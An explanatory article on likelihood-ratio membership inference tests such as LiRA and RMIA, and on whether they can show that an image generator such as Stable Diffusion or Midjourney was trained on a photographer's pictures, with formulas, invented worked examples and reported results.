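# Likelihood-ratio membership tests as evidence that an image generator was trained on a creator's work

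## What is a membership test, and why would an artist want one?

A membership test is a statistical procedure for judging whether a particular item, here an image, was in a machine-learning model's training set. Computer scientists developed these tests to measure how much a model leaks about private data, which is why the privacy literature calls them membership inference attacks. Creators can also use them to check whether a developer trained a model on their work, as Joseph and Hoshen (2026) note in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*.

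A photographer who suspects that an image generator learned from pictures she posted online could most simply check a list of its training data, but the companies behind the large commercial generators seldom publish one. Midjourney, which runs one of the best-known generators, publishes only general descriptions. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure required by California law, describes "billions of images, text, and audiovisual content", some of it crawled from the public web. It adds that some of the data may be under copyright and that the company relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits certain uses without the owner's consent. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the European Union requires, gives the number of images as more than one billion and includes photography and visual art among them. In the field for the most relevant domain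 names crawled, the company entered ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites".

A fuller answer on that form might tell the photographer that the developer scraped the site that hosts her portfolio, but it would not tell her which of her pictures the crawler collected or which of those the developer kept after filtering. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped (smaller firms may list fewer), and the Commission limited the detail for some sources to protect trade secrets. The Commission has had power to enforce the rule since August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

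Compliance so far is uneven. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin gives Midjourney's summary a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives the summary for Adobe's Firefly generator a C+ and a B+. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none, including the FLUX.2 image generators from the German company Black Forest Labs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training data is among the subjects AI companies disclose least about. Midjourney tied for last place in that index, with 14 points out of 100, though it was scored before it made either of its 2026 disclosures.

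Instead of using a membership test, the photographer could sometimes point to generated pictures that look like hers, but resemblance is an uncertain guide to what was in the training set. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT built generators out of many components, each trained on a different slice of the data, so that they could switch off every component that had trained on a given image. WebWire's *When AI art has no author* reports that they found the effect of any one image on a generated picture shrank as the training set grew. With the larger training sets, they could often remove an image, or all the images by one artist, and get the same picture out. Their largest training sets held a little over 160,000 images, far fewer than Midjourney's. If the pattern holds at Midjourney's scale, a developer could have trained on the photographer's whole portfolio without any single output revealing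 it.

A membership test tries to determine directly whether a work was in an image generator's training set. Whether this helps an artist depends first on whether the test detects training reliably enough for a positive result to be informative. Now that creators are suing over image generators, it also depends on whether the result can persuade a court, which even a reliable test might not do.

### How diffusion training works

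Most research on testing image generators concerns diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) call diffusion models "nothing more than image denoisers".

In each step of training, the software takes an image from the training set and adds random noise to it, like the grain on a badly underexposed photograph. The amount of noise varies at random from step to step, from almost none to so much that nothing of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy image, along with a number that indicates how much noise it contains, and predicts the noise. In a text-to-image model it receives the caption as well. The software then compares the prediction with the noise it actually added, and the squared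 difference between the two is the denoising loss:

$$L(x,t,\varepsilon)=\left\|\,\varepsilon-f\!\left(\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t\right)\right\|^2$$

Here *x* is the image, *ε* the noise, *f* the network and *t* the noise level. The quantity *a<sub>t</sub>* falls from 1, where the image is clean, to 0, where only noise is left. After computing the loss, the software adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower it, then moves on to other images. To generate a new picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Many current generators train and generate with compressed versions of images, which saves computation and discards some fine detail.

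A diffusion model's loss on an image depends on the noise level and on the particular noise drawn. A tester has to fix the level, and the choice makes a large difference. Whether or not the model trained on a picture, the prediction is easy with very little noise and hopeless with a great deal. In small models with 1,000 noise levels, Nasr and colleagues got the best results between levels 50 and 300. Averaging the loss over several draws of noise at the chosen level makes it steadier.

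The loss can be evidence of membership because every training step lowers the loss on the images in that step. Much of the improvement is general, so a network that gets better at removing noise from a thousand portraits also gets better at portraits it never trained on. Some of the improvement is specific to the training images, down to an odd shadow or the pattern on a scarf. A model therefore tends to have a somewhat lower loss on an image if it trained on that image than if it hadn't. Loss-based membership tests look for this difference, which can be very small.

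### The vocabulary of testing

The target model is the one whose training data is in dispute. An image in its training set is a member, and any other image is a non-member. A reference model is one that the tester trains or obtains to compare with the target model.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. One player trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over an image from the training set or a fresh image from the same source. The other player, who can query the model, has to say which it is. In practice, most tests compute a score for the image and classify it as a member of the training set if the score passes some threshold.

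Two rates describe how well a test performs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. If a developer used none of a photographer's 1,000 pictures, a test with an FPR of 1% would still flag about ten of them. A stricter threshold lowers that number, but it also lowers the TPR, so the test misses more of the pictures a developer did use. Many tests have a low TPR at any threshold strict enough to be useful, so a negative result is weak evidence that an image was left out of training. Joseph and Hoshen warn explicitly that it is not proof.

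It also matters when the model trained on the image. In pretraining, developers train a generator on a very large collection, often hundreds of millions of images or more. They or others may later fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set, for example to make it good at one artist's style. A photographer whose pictures a crawler picked up from the web will usually be asking about pretraining, which is the harder case. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, point out that models retain far more about individual fine-tuning images than about individual pretraining images, and that researchers have commonly tried their tests on fine-tuned models because they control which images are members there. High success rates from such experiments do not carry over to a picture that was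 one of a billion in pretraining.

### What the tester can get at

Whether the tester can measure the loss, as assumed so far, depends on her access to the target model. Researchers distinguish three levels of access.

In black-box access, a tester can only enter prompts and see the images that come back. Commercial image services give the public this kind of access. The tester cannot compute the denoising loss, because that requires giving the network a noised copy of her photograph and reading its prediction. She can instead prompt the service with descriptions of her photograph and measure how similar the results are to it. Qi and colleagues develop this approach.

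The intermediate level, gray-box access, gives the tester loss values or the intermediate steps of denoising. White-box access gives her the full weights, from which she can compute anything she wants, including how each weight would change if the model trained on her image once more. The line between the two is partly a matter of convention. Few services provide loss values, so a tester who has them usually has the whole model on her own computer and, as Joseph and Hoshen observe, is just avoiding the heavier computation that the weights would allow. Nasr and colleagues omit the middle category and treat anyone who can run the model on images of their choice as having white-box access.

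In practice, whether the photographer can measure a model's loss on her pictures depends on whether she can download the model or only reach it through a website. She, or an expert she hires, can download Stable Diffusion and measure its loss on every picture she has taken. Midjourney is available only through a website, so she would need the company's cooperation or a court order to do the same.

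### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

If the artist does have the loss for each image, the obvious test is to pick a threshold and call every image with a loss below it a member. Researchers have often judged this test, and others like it, by average accuracy, which is how often the test is right on equal numbers of members and non-members. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

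Carlini and colleagues showed how badly that figure can mislead. They trained a network on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and kept another 25,000 aside as non-members. The network was a classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, and not a generator, but the lesson applies to both. The plain loss threshold was right 60% of the time overall. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, about 500 pictures that the test rates as the most likely members, only 48% had been in the training set.

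The 60% came from the other end of the scale, where the test was right every time in calling the 1% of images with the highest loss non-members. The test would have been more useful to a developer who wanted to show that certain pictures were absent than to a photographer who wanted to show that hers were present. At a threshold strict enough to hold the FPR to 0.1%, it found no members, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

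Some images are easier to denoise than others, which makes a single loss threshold unreliable. A good model will have a low loss on a photograph of an empty sky whether or not it trained on it. A crowded street market is harder, and its loss may stay fairly high even after training. A single threshold for all images therefore treats the sky as more likely to be a member, regardless of which one the model trained on. The images with the lowest losses are mostly easy ones, so the test is unreliable even for the images it rates as most likely to be members.

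Diffusion models have the same problem. Joseph and Hoshen trained one on half of CIFAR-10 and measured the loss at the noise level that best separated members from non-members. Even at that level, the two groups' loss distributions overlapped by 45%. The plain threshold scored 78% on average, much better than on the classifier, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it identified only about 7% of the members.

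A test used to support an accusation needs reliable positive results. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this because it counts a missed member and a false accusation equally, and doesn't show which cases the test gets right. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary tests, one that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but a positive result from the first test is close to conclusive for someone in the known group, while one from the second is almost no evidence at all. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less, and a photographer's lawyer would have good reason to ask for the same figure.

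A better test would judge each picture separately instead of comparing the sky with the street market. It would compare the model's loss on a picture with the loss expected if the model had trained on that picture and the loss expected if it had not. Reference models can provide both expected losses, and Carlini and colleagues built the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) on this comparison.

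## How does the likelihood-ratio test work?

For each picture, LiRA estimates one range of losses for models trained on it and another for models that weren't, then checks which range the target model's loss fits better. A picture's difficulty shifts both ranges together, so it has little effect on the comparison.

### Training the reference models

The tester starts with a large pool of images that resemble the target model's training data, and adds the pictures she wants to test. She then trains a number of reference models, each on a random half of the pool. Carlini and colleagues choose the halves so that exactly half of the models train on each image. With 256 reference models, each picture has 128 IN models, which trained on it, and 128 OUT models, which did not. An IN model for one picture can be an OUT model for another, so the tester can use the same 256 models whether she has one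 picture to test or 1,000.

The tester needs many models because training is partly random. Two networks trained on the same images still differ slightly, since they start from different random weights and go through the images in a different order. The other images in a model's half also affect its loss. A model that trained on six other photographs of a street market will probably have a lower loss on the seventh, whether or not the seventh was in its half. If the tester had only one IN model and one OUT model, she could not tell the effect of the picture from these other differences. With 128 of each, the differences show up as spread around an average.

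She next computes every reference model's loss on the picture, which for diffusion models means fixing a noise level and using it throughout. She summarises the 128 IN losses with a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, and does the same for the 128 OUT losses. Each curve takes two numbers, a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, so she has four numbers to estimate per picture. Finally she computes the target model's loss *ℓ* on the picture and divides the height of the IN curve at that point by the height of the OUT curve:

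$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},\qquad \mathcal N(\ell;\,\mu,\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(\ell-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The result *Λ* is the LiRA score. A score above 1 means the target model's loss is more typical of models that trained on the picture than of models that did not. The tester flags the picture if the score passes a threshold, which she sets well above 1 to keep false positives rare.

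Carlini and colleagues divide the IN density by the OUT density, so a high score points to membership. Some later papers invert the ratio. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides OUT by IN and flags low values. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) also prints OUT over IN but flags high values, which taken literally would pick out the non-members.

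### Two invented images

Suppose the photographer tests two pictures, using made-up numbers. Image A shows a crowded market. Its OUT models have a mean loss of 0.120 and its IN models 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in both groups. The target model's loss on it is 0.109. Image B shows an empty sky. Its OUT models have a mean loss of 0.080 and its IN models 0.078, with the same standard deviations. The target model's loss on it is 0.079.

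For image A, the target's loss is a quarter of a standard deviation below the IN mean and 2.75 standard deviations below the OUT mean. It would be an ordinary result for a model that trained on the picture and a very unusual one for a model that didn't. Since the two standard deviations are equal, the fractions in front of the exponentials cancel, and the score is

$$\Lambda_A=e^{(2.75^2-0.25^2)/2}=e^{3.75}\approx 43$$

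For image B, the loss lies halfway between the two means, so the curves have the same height there. The score is therefore 1, which is no evidence either way.

Loss alone would rank these two pictures in the wrong order. B has a lower loss than A, so any threshold that flags A also flags B, and a stricter threshold can flag only B.

The score of 43 means that the observed loss is about 43 times as likely if the model trained on image A as if it did not. The odds that the developer used the image are not necessarily 43 to 1, because they also depend on how plausible that was before the test.

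Image B also shows that the test can provide little evidence about some pictures, however many reference models the tester trains. Training on B lowers the loss by only half a standard deviation. For B to score 43, the target model's loss would have to be 0.049, more than seven standard deviations below even the IN mean, which would practically never happen. How much training changes the loss is separate from how high the loss was to begin with. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses on individual pictures. Some pictures had a high loss when left out and a very low one when included, while others changed much less.

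Training on a picture tends to change its loss more when the picture is unusual. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from a different collection to the training data, the IN and OUT losses on those images were further apart on average than on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap also depends on how the developer trains the model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found that standard techniques against overfitting, which is fitting the training examples too closely, made LiRA considerably weaker. These techniques also make models work better on new data, so developers have reason to use them anyway.

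### Why the test uses a ratio, and why a ratio of losses

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 statistical theorem, justifies using a likelihood ratio. It applies to a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, here that the model was trained on the picture and that it was not. According to the lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate than one that flags a case when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold.

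The tester has to decide which values of the loss should lead her to flag the picture, while keeping false positives within a fixed limit. Each value she adds raises the false-positive rate in proportion to how often OUT models have that loss, and catches members in proportion to how often IN models have it. She does best by first adding the values that catch the most members per false alarm, which are those where the IN density divided by the OUT density is highest.

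Strictly, the ratio in the lemma uses everything the tester can observe. If she has the target model's weights, it is the probability that training with the picture produces this exact model, divided by the probability that training without the picture does. Nobody can compute either probability for a network with hundreds of millions of weights, or train enough reference models to estimate them. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the whole model with one number, its loss on the picture. A hundred or so values are enough to roughly estimate how that number is distributed.

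This could in principle throw away most of the evidence, but there is a theoretical argument that it need not. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assumed that training produces any given set of weights with a probability that falls exponentially as the total loss on the training images rises. The total is a sum with one term per image. When they divided the probability with the picture by the probability without it, the terms for all the other images cancelled, leaving

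$$\log\frac{p(\text{model}\mid\text{in})}{p(\text{model}\mid\text{out})}=\frac{\tau(x)-\ell(x)}{T}$$

for a given set of other training images. Here *T* measures how random the training is, and *τ(x)* is roughly the typical loss on the picture among models that did not train on it. The target model enters the formula only through *ℓ(x)*. Under this assumption, a tester with the full weights can do no better than one who has only the loss.

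Real training fits the assumption only approximately, so the result is encouraging but not a guarantee. Carlini and colleagues tried adding a measure from inside the network of how much a further training step on the picture would change the weights. This improved average performance, but they saw no improvement at low false-positive rates. Both results are about classifiers. A diffusion model has a different loss at each noise level, so testing at only one level leaves out more information than testing a classifier does.

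### The logit transform

Carlini and colleagues could not fit bell curves directly to their losses. A classifier gives a probability *p* to the correct label, and its loss is −log *p*. On pictures it trained on, *p* is often very close to 1, so the losses crowd up against zero and trail off on one side. The probabilities themselves crowd up against 1. They therefore converted each probability to the logit scale:

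$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit scale spreads out probabilities that are crowded near 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. A high logit corresponds to a low loss. On this scale, the IN and OUT values were each close to a bell curve. The choice of scale changed the results at low false-positive rates by orders of magnitude, though average performance was similar on all the scales.

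A denoising loss is a squared error and contains no probability of a correct label for the logit to transform. The tester has to fit the curves to the loss itself or find another transformation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) compared several quantities that LiRA could use on language models and chose the plain loss. Their results were modest, but the test clearly beat guessing, so it can work without the logit.

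### Earlier corrections for difficulty

Before LiRA, Sablayrolles and colleagues allowed for image difficulty in 2019 by giving each image its own threshold. They trained 30 reference models on random halves of a pool, so each image had about 15 IN and 15 OUT models, and picked the loss value that best separated the two groups. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a threshold near the midpoint of the two groups' means. For image A, that midpoint would be about 0.115, and the target's loss of 0.109 is well below it. For image B, it would be 0.079, exactly the target's loss.

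Individual thresholds did not look very promising at the time. They were 77.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.1% for a single threshold. Sablayrolles and colleagues went back to the single threshold for their larger experiment.

In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) simplified the correction and gave it its usual name, difficulty calibration. Their score is the average loss of models that did not train on the image, minus the target's loss. Image A would score 0.011 and image B 0.001. They trained only one reference model for most of their experiments.

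On CIFAR-10, this correction lowered the best average accuracy from 71.2% to 65.7% but raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731. The AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The images with the highest scores were now mostly members, which is more useful to an accuser than the higher AUC.

LiRA also accounts for the spread of the losses, meaning how much they vary from model to model. A third invented picture, image C, has an OUT mean of 0.150, an IN mean of 0.140 and a target loss of 0.139. The loss is 0.011 below the OUT mean and 0.006 below the midpoint, exactly as for image A, so both earlier corrections treat A and C alike. But the losses on C vary much more than those on A, with a standard deviation of 0.020. A drop of 0.011 is therefore within the normal variation, and the LiRA score is only about 1.2.

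Carlini and colleagues compared all these tests on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 256 reference models for those that need them:

| Test | What the tester compares the target's loss with | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss threshold | One value for all images | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Watson and colleagues | The image's mean OUT loss | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | A threshold between the image's IN and OUT losses | 1.7% | 56.3% |
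| LiRA | The image's full IN and OUT curves | 8.4% | 63.8% |

Although the 2019 method had the lowest average accuracy of the four, it was the best of them before LiRA by the measure that matters for an accusation.

The 8.4% figure is partly due to a technique unrelated to the ratio. Developers often train classifiers on each picture plus mirrored and slightly shifted copies, so Carlini and colleagues measured the target's response to 18 such versions. LiRA found 5.6% of members using the original alone and 7.5% using the original and its mirror image. The fairest comparison with the earlier corrections is therefore 5.6% against 1.3% and 1.7%. Nearly all of this large improvement came from fitting the curves after the logit transform, since the transform alone raised the 2019 method only from 1.7% to 1.9%.

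Even at a true-positive rate of 8.4%, the test misses more than nine in ten members. At the same rates, LiRA would flag about 84 of the photographer's 1,000 pictures if the developer had used them all, and about one if the developer had used none.

### The offline version

In the version described so far, which Carlini and colleagues call online, the tester must train IN models on the pictures in question, so she has to train new reference models whenever a photographer brings new pictures. In the offline version, she uses only OUT models, all trained in advance without any of the pictures.

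With no IN curve there is no ratio to compute. The tester instead asks how often a model that did not train on the picture would have a loss at least as low as the target's. For a loss that follows a bell curve, the answer is the area under the OUT curve to the left of *ℓ*:

$$p_{\text{out}}=\Pr[Z\le \ell],\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)$$

This is a tail probability, and small values point to membership. It is about 0.003 for image A and about 0.40 for image B. The tester flags a picture if the probability is below her target false-positive rate, so she would flag A at a rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues work with logits, so they use the other tail and report one minus its probability, which makes high scores point to membership.

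A tail probability measures only how unusual the loss would be for a non-member, not how typical it would be for a member. A picture can therefore look suspicious even if training on it would barely have changed its loss. Carlini and colleagues found that this limitation made little difference in practice, and the offline version identified 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

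Others have had trouble matching that result. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) ran the original code and got much weaker performance from the offline version, as they say two other groups did. With 127 OUT models on CIFAR-10, the offline version found 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, against 3.4% for the online version with 254 models. In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that their own test found 5.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, by their estimate about two and a half times the figure for offline LiRA. That implies roughly 2% for offline LiRA, far below 7.1%. The set-ups differ, but the online version is the safer basis for claims about what LiRA can do.

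### Cheaper tests

One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers takes about six minutes to train, so 256 of them take roughly a day on a single machine. Training even one reference model for a large image generator is a major expense. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies the need to train reference models as still the main obstacle to using these tests routinely on large models.

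Carlini and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 64 reference models. With fewer than that, the tester does better to estimate a separate mean for each picture but a single standard deviation for all of them, because a handful of losses is too few to give a reliable standard deviation for each picture. Hayes and colleagues saw a similar levelling off in a language model. The AUC rose by 13.3% from one reference model to eight and by another 7.6% from eight to 64, but by only 0.2% from 128 to 256.

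Watson and colleagues tried a different way to reduce computation, for testers who have the target model's weights. They continued training the target model on other data to weaken the influence of its original training images, then used the result as the reference model. On CIFAR-10, this gave an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.731 for a reference model trained from scratch.

The best-known cheaper alternative to LiRA is the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed to work with very few reference models. It makes up for them with a large set of ordinary comparison images. For the picture *x*, the tester computes how much more probable the target model makes it than the reference models do on average. She computes the same quantity for each comparison image *z*, and divides the one by the other:

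$$\mathrm{LR}(x,z)=\frac{\Pr(x\mid\text{target})\,/\,\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z\mid\text{target})\,/\,\Pr(z)}$$

Here Pr(*x*) and Pr(*z*) are the averages over reference models. The RMIA score is the share of comparison images for which this ratio is at least a chosen value *γ*. With *γ* set to 1, a score of 0.99 means the target model's probability for the photographer's picture, divided by the reference models' average, is at least as high as the same figure for 99% of the comparison images. If the comparison images are a fair sample of the same kind of picture, flagging every score of 0.99 or more should give a false-positive rate of about 1%.

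With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA found 1.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.5% for offline LiRA. RMIA's AUC was 0.69, while offline LiRA's was 0.53, barely better than guessing. RMIA's AUC rose from 0.59 with 25 comparison images to 0.68 with 2,500, but only to 0.69 with 25,000.

It is less clear which test is better when the tester has many reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that RMIA still did better with 254, identifying 4.3% of members to LiRA's 3.4%, but the results varied enough between target models that the gap is not decisive. Hayes and colleagues tried both on language models and found LiRA more effective. Jebreel and Sánchez, citing several other comparisons, conclude that none of the newer methods beats LiRA once the tester has more than 128 reference models. A tester who has only a few has good reason to prefer RMIA,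 but to use it on a diffusion model, she first needs a substitute for the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label.

### What the test depends on

Carlini and colleagues trained most of their target models themselves, so they could make the reference models match them. Zhu and colleagues write that a tester is normally assumed to know what kind of data the developer used, the design of the network and the training procedure. The tester also needs the target model's loss, and the reference losses need to roughly follow a bell curve.

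The reference models do not have to share any training images with the target. Carlini and colleagues tested this with CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with similar pictures from ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. LiRA did just as well with no shared images. It found fewer members when the target trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures and the reference models on the ImageNet ones, even though both sets show the same ten kinds of object.

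A mismatch can also create false positives. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*, examined non-members that still looked like members after calibration because the target model did well on them and the reference model did badly. The most plausible explanation, they argue, is that these images had many close neighbours in the target's training set. For example, the test could wrongly flag a photo that a photographer never published if the developer trained on a dozen others from the same shoot and her reference models trained on none of them.

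He and colleagues describe another way calibration can fail. If the target model has a high loss on a non-member but the reference models' average loss is even higher, subtracting that average makes the picture look like a member, even though the high loss alone was good evidence that it wasn't. Their test therefore uses both the original and the calibrated loss.

The test works best when the reference models have a similar network and training recipe to the model being tested, but small mismatches did little harm in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. When they tested a standard 34-layer classifier using reference models with 18 or 50 layers, the true-positive rate dropped from 5% to 4%. Using the wrong rule for updating the weights had little effect. Guessing wrongly how the developer altered the training images, such as by mirroring, shifting or partly masking them, did the most harm.

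The test also depends on other training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) studied testers who do not know these settings. The test was significantly weaker when they chose the settings that made the reference models most accurate. It was nearly as strong as with the true settings when they instead matched the reference models' losses to the target's as closely as possible. But these models were fine-tuned classifiers, so training one for each combination of settings takes little compute. Imitating the pretraining of an image generator would require a training run for every guess. Even with a good imitation, a threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate on the reference models may not give it on the target.

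To measure a text-to-image model's loss on her picture, the photographer needs access to the model and the caption the developer paired with the picture in training. The model's prediction depends on that caption, which plays a part similar to the picture's label in the standard version of the test. There, the tester knows the correct label for each picture, but a photographer may not know the caption, particularly if the developer replaced the captions it found online.

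The test assumes that losses are close to a bell curve, and this assumption matters most at low false-positive rates. With 128 OUT models, a tester is unlikely to observe a loss so low that only one non-member in 1,000 would have it, so she estimates the probability of such a loss by extending the fitted curve beyond her data. Without the curve, she would have to count how many OUT losses are lower than the target's. Carlini and colleagues note that a tester who counts losses from N reference models cannot target a false-positive rate below 1/N.

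For image A, the bell curve implies that about one OUT model in 340 would have a loss as low as the target's, so she would most likely see none among her 128. If the true distribution has a longer tail on the low side, such low losses are more common among non-members than the score of 43 implies, and her data could easily show no sign of the longer tail.

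## How well does it work when the training images are known?

Outsiders cannot check a membership test against a commercial generator, because they do not know which images it was trained on. Researchers therefore try their tests on models with known training sets, usually ones they trained themselves. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to train a model on part of a pool of images from one source and hold back the rest as non-members. If the split is random, the two groups differ only by chance and by training, so a test that clearly separates them must be detecting the training. The researchers also know which images are non-members, so they can count false positives and set the threshold to give the false positive rate they want.

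### LiRA on small diffusion models

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tested LiRA on diffusion models. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so each image had about eight IN models and eight OUT models, far fewer than the 128 of each that Carlini and colleagues used for classifiers. But each model had 25,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% meant 25 false alarms, enough to measure that rate.

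The tester has to measure the target and reference models at the same noise level, or the difference in noise would outweigh the small difference that training makes. To choose the level, Nasr and colleagues ran LiRA at each of the 1,000 levels and so arrived at the range of 50 to 300. At these middle levels, the noise hides the details of a photograph but leaves the scene recognisable, so a network trained on the photograph can fill in those details more accurately than one that wasn't. At level 100, LiRA found 71% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

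At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same test found only 7% of members. Part of the problem was that some draws of noise are easier to predict than others, which spreads out the IN and OUT losses. Nasr and colleagues averaged the loss over up to 20 draws, which shrinks that part of the spread by a factor of up to about 4.5, the square root of 20. They also averaged over each picture and its mirror image, because the models had trained on both. Together, the two changes raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 44%.

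These rates are much higher than those for classifiers. Nasr and colleagues report a rate below 20% for the best classifiers trained on the same data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They suggest the difference is partly because developers often train diffusion models for far longer. LiRA worked best on pictures that looked unlike the rest of CIFAR-10. The hardest pictures all had duplicates elsewhere in the collection, which makes it less clear what it means for one copy to be a member.

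Models that generated better images also leaked more about their training data. Nasr and colleagues tested their models at several points during training and rated image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. As quality improved, LiRA's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. They concluded that future, stronger generators may be even less private.

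The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because quality and repetition rose together. After a model had processed 5 million training examples, or about 200 passes over its 25,000 pictures, LiRA found 5% of the members. After 102 million examples, or about 4,080 passes, it found 99%. The test was always right about pictures the model had processed more than 2,000 times. A developer can also improve a generator by training it on more pictures instead of repeating the same ones, and nothing in these results suggests that doing so would make any one picture easier to detect.

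Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, showed how much LiRA depends on favourable conditions. They ran it with only a few reference models on a diffusion model trained for 400 passes over 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. It identified 1.45% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%, hardly better than flagging pictures at random.

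Their own test did far better on the same model, but it needs the full weights. For each picture, they computed the gradient, which is how much each weight would change in a further training step on that picture. They reduced it to one number per layer and trained a classifier to tell members from non-members, using reference models whose members they knew. This test found 99.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% and 82.9% at 0.1%. A classifier given the losses at the same ten noise levels instead of the gradients found only 13.8% at a rate of 1%, so the advantage came from the gradients rather than from using several noise levels. Carlini and colleagues had seen no such benefit at low false-positive rates when they added gradients to LiRA on classifiers.

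### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Training reference models takes the most computation in LiRA. For a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, the base checkpoint can serve as a ready-made reference model. Anyone can download it, it has the same design as the target, and it comes from just before the disputed training.

Joseph and Hoshen built a test on this in October 2026, which they call Reference-Model Calibration. The tester adds the same noise to the picture for both models, measures each model's loss, and subtracts the logarithms:

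$$r(x)=\log L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\log L_{\text{base}}(x)$$

A negative score means that fine-tuning lowered the loss on the picture, and a more negative score is a stronger sign of membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss fell from 0.120 to 0.108 on a picture of a street market and from 0.080 to 0.079 on a picture of an empty sky. The scores are about −0.105 and −0.013, so the market picture shows a much stronger sign of membership, even though the sky picture still has the lower loss.

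Joseph and Hoshen fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captioned Pokémon pictures and on everyday photographs from MS-COCO and Flickr30k. On MS-COCO, the logarithms of the base and fine-tuned models' losses had a correlation of 0.989. Almost all the variation in loss between pictures therefore existed before fine-tuning, and subtracting the base model's loss removes most of it.

The comparison is with CLiD, an earlier test that measures how much a picture's caption helps the model denoise it. CLiD used the true captions, while Reference-Model Calibration used none. The table gives the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the table, a query is one run of a model on a noised picture.

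| Collection | Pictures used in fine-tuning | CLiD, 15 queries | Base-checkpoint test, 2 queries | Base-checkpoint test, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 64.8% | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| MS-COCO | 2,500 | 44.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| Flickr30k | 10,000 | 47.1% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

The results are very strong, and the test can run on a home computer with a good graphics card. It also doesn't need the training captions, which an artist may not know.

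However, one base checkpoint gives a difference of losses, not a full likelihood ratio. To compute a LiRA score for the market picture, the tester would need to know how much the loss varies among models fine-tuned with the picture and among models fine-tuned without it, and she can't learn either from a single checkpoint. She knows that the loss fell by about 10%, but not how often fine-tuning on other pictures would have produced the same fall. The method is closer to Watson and colleagues' difficulty calibration, with one reference model and a logarithm added.

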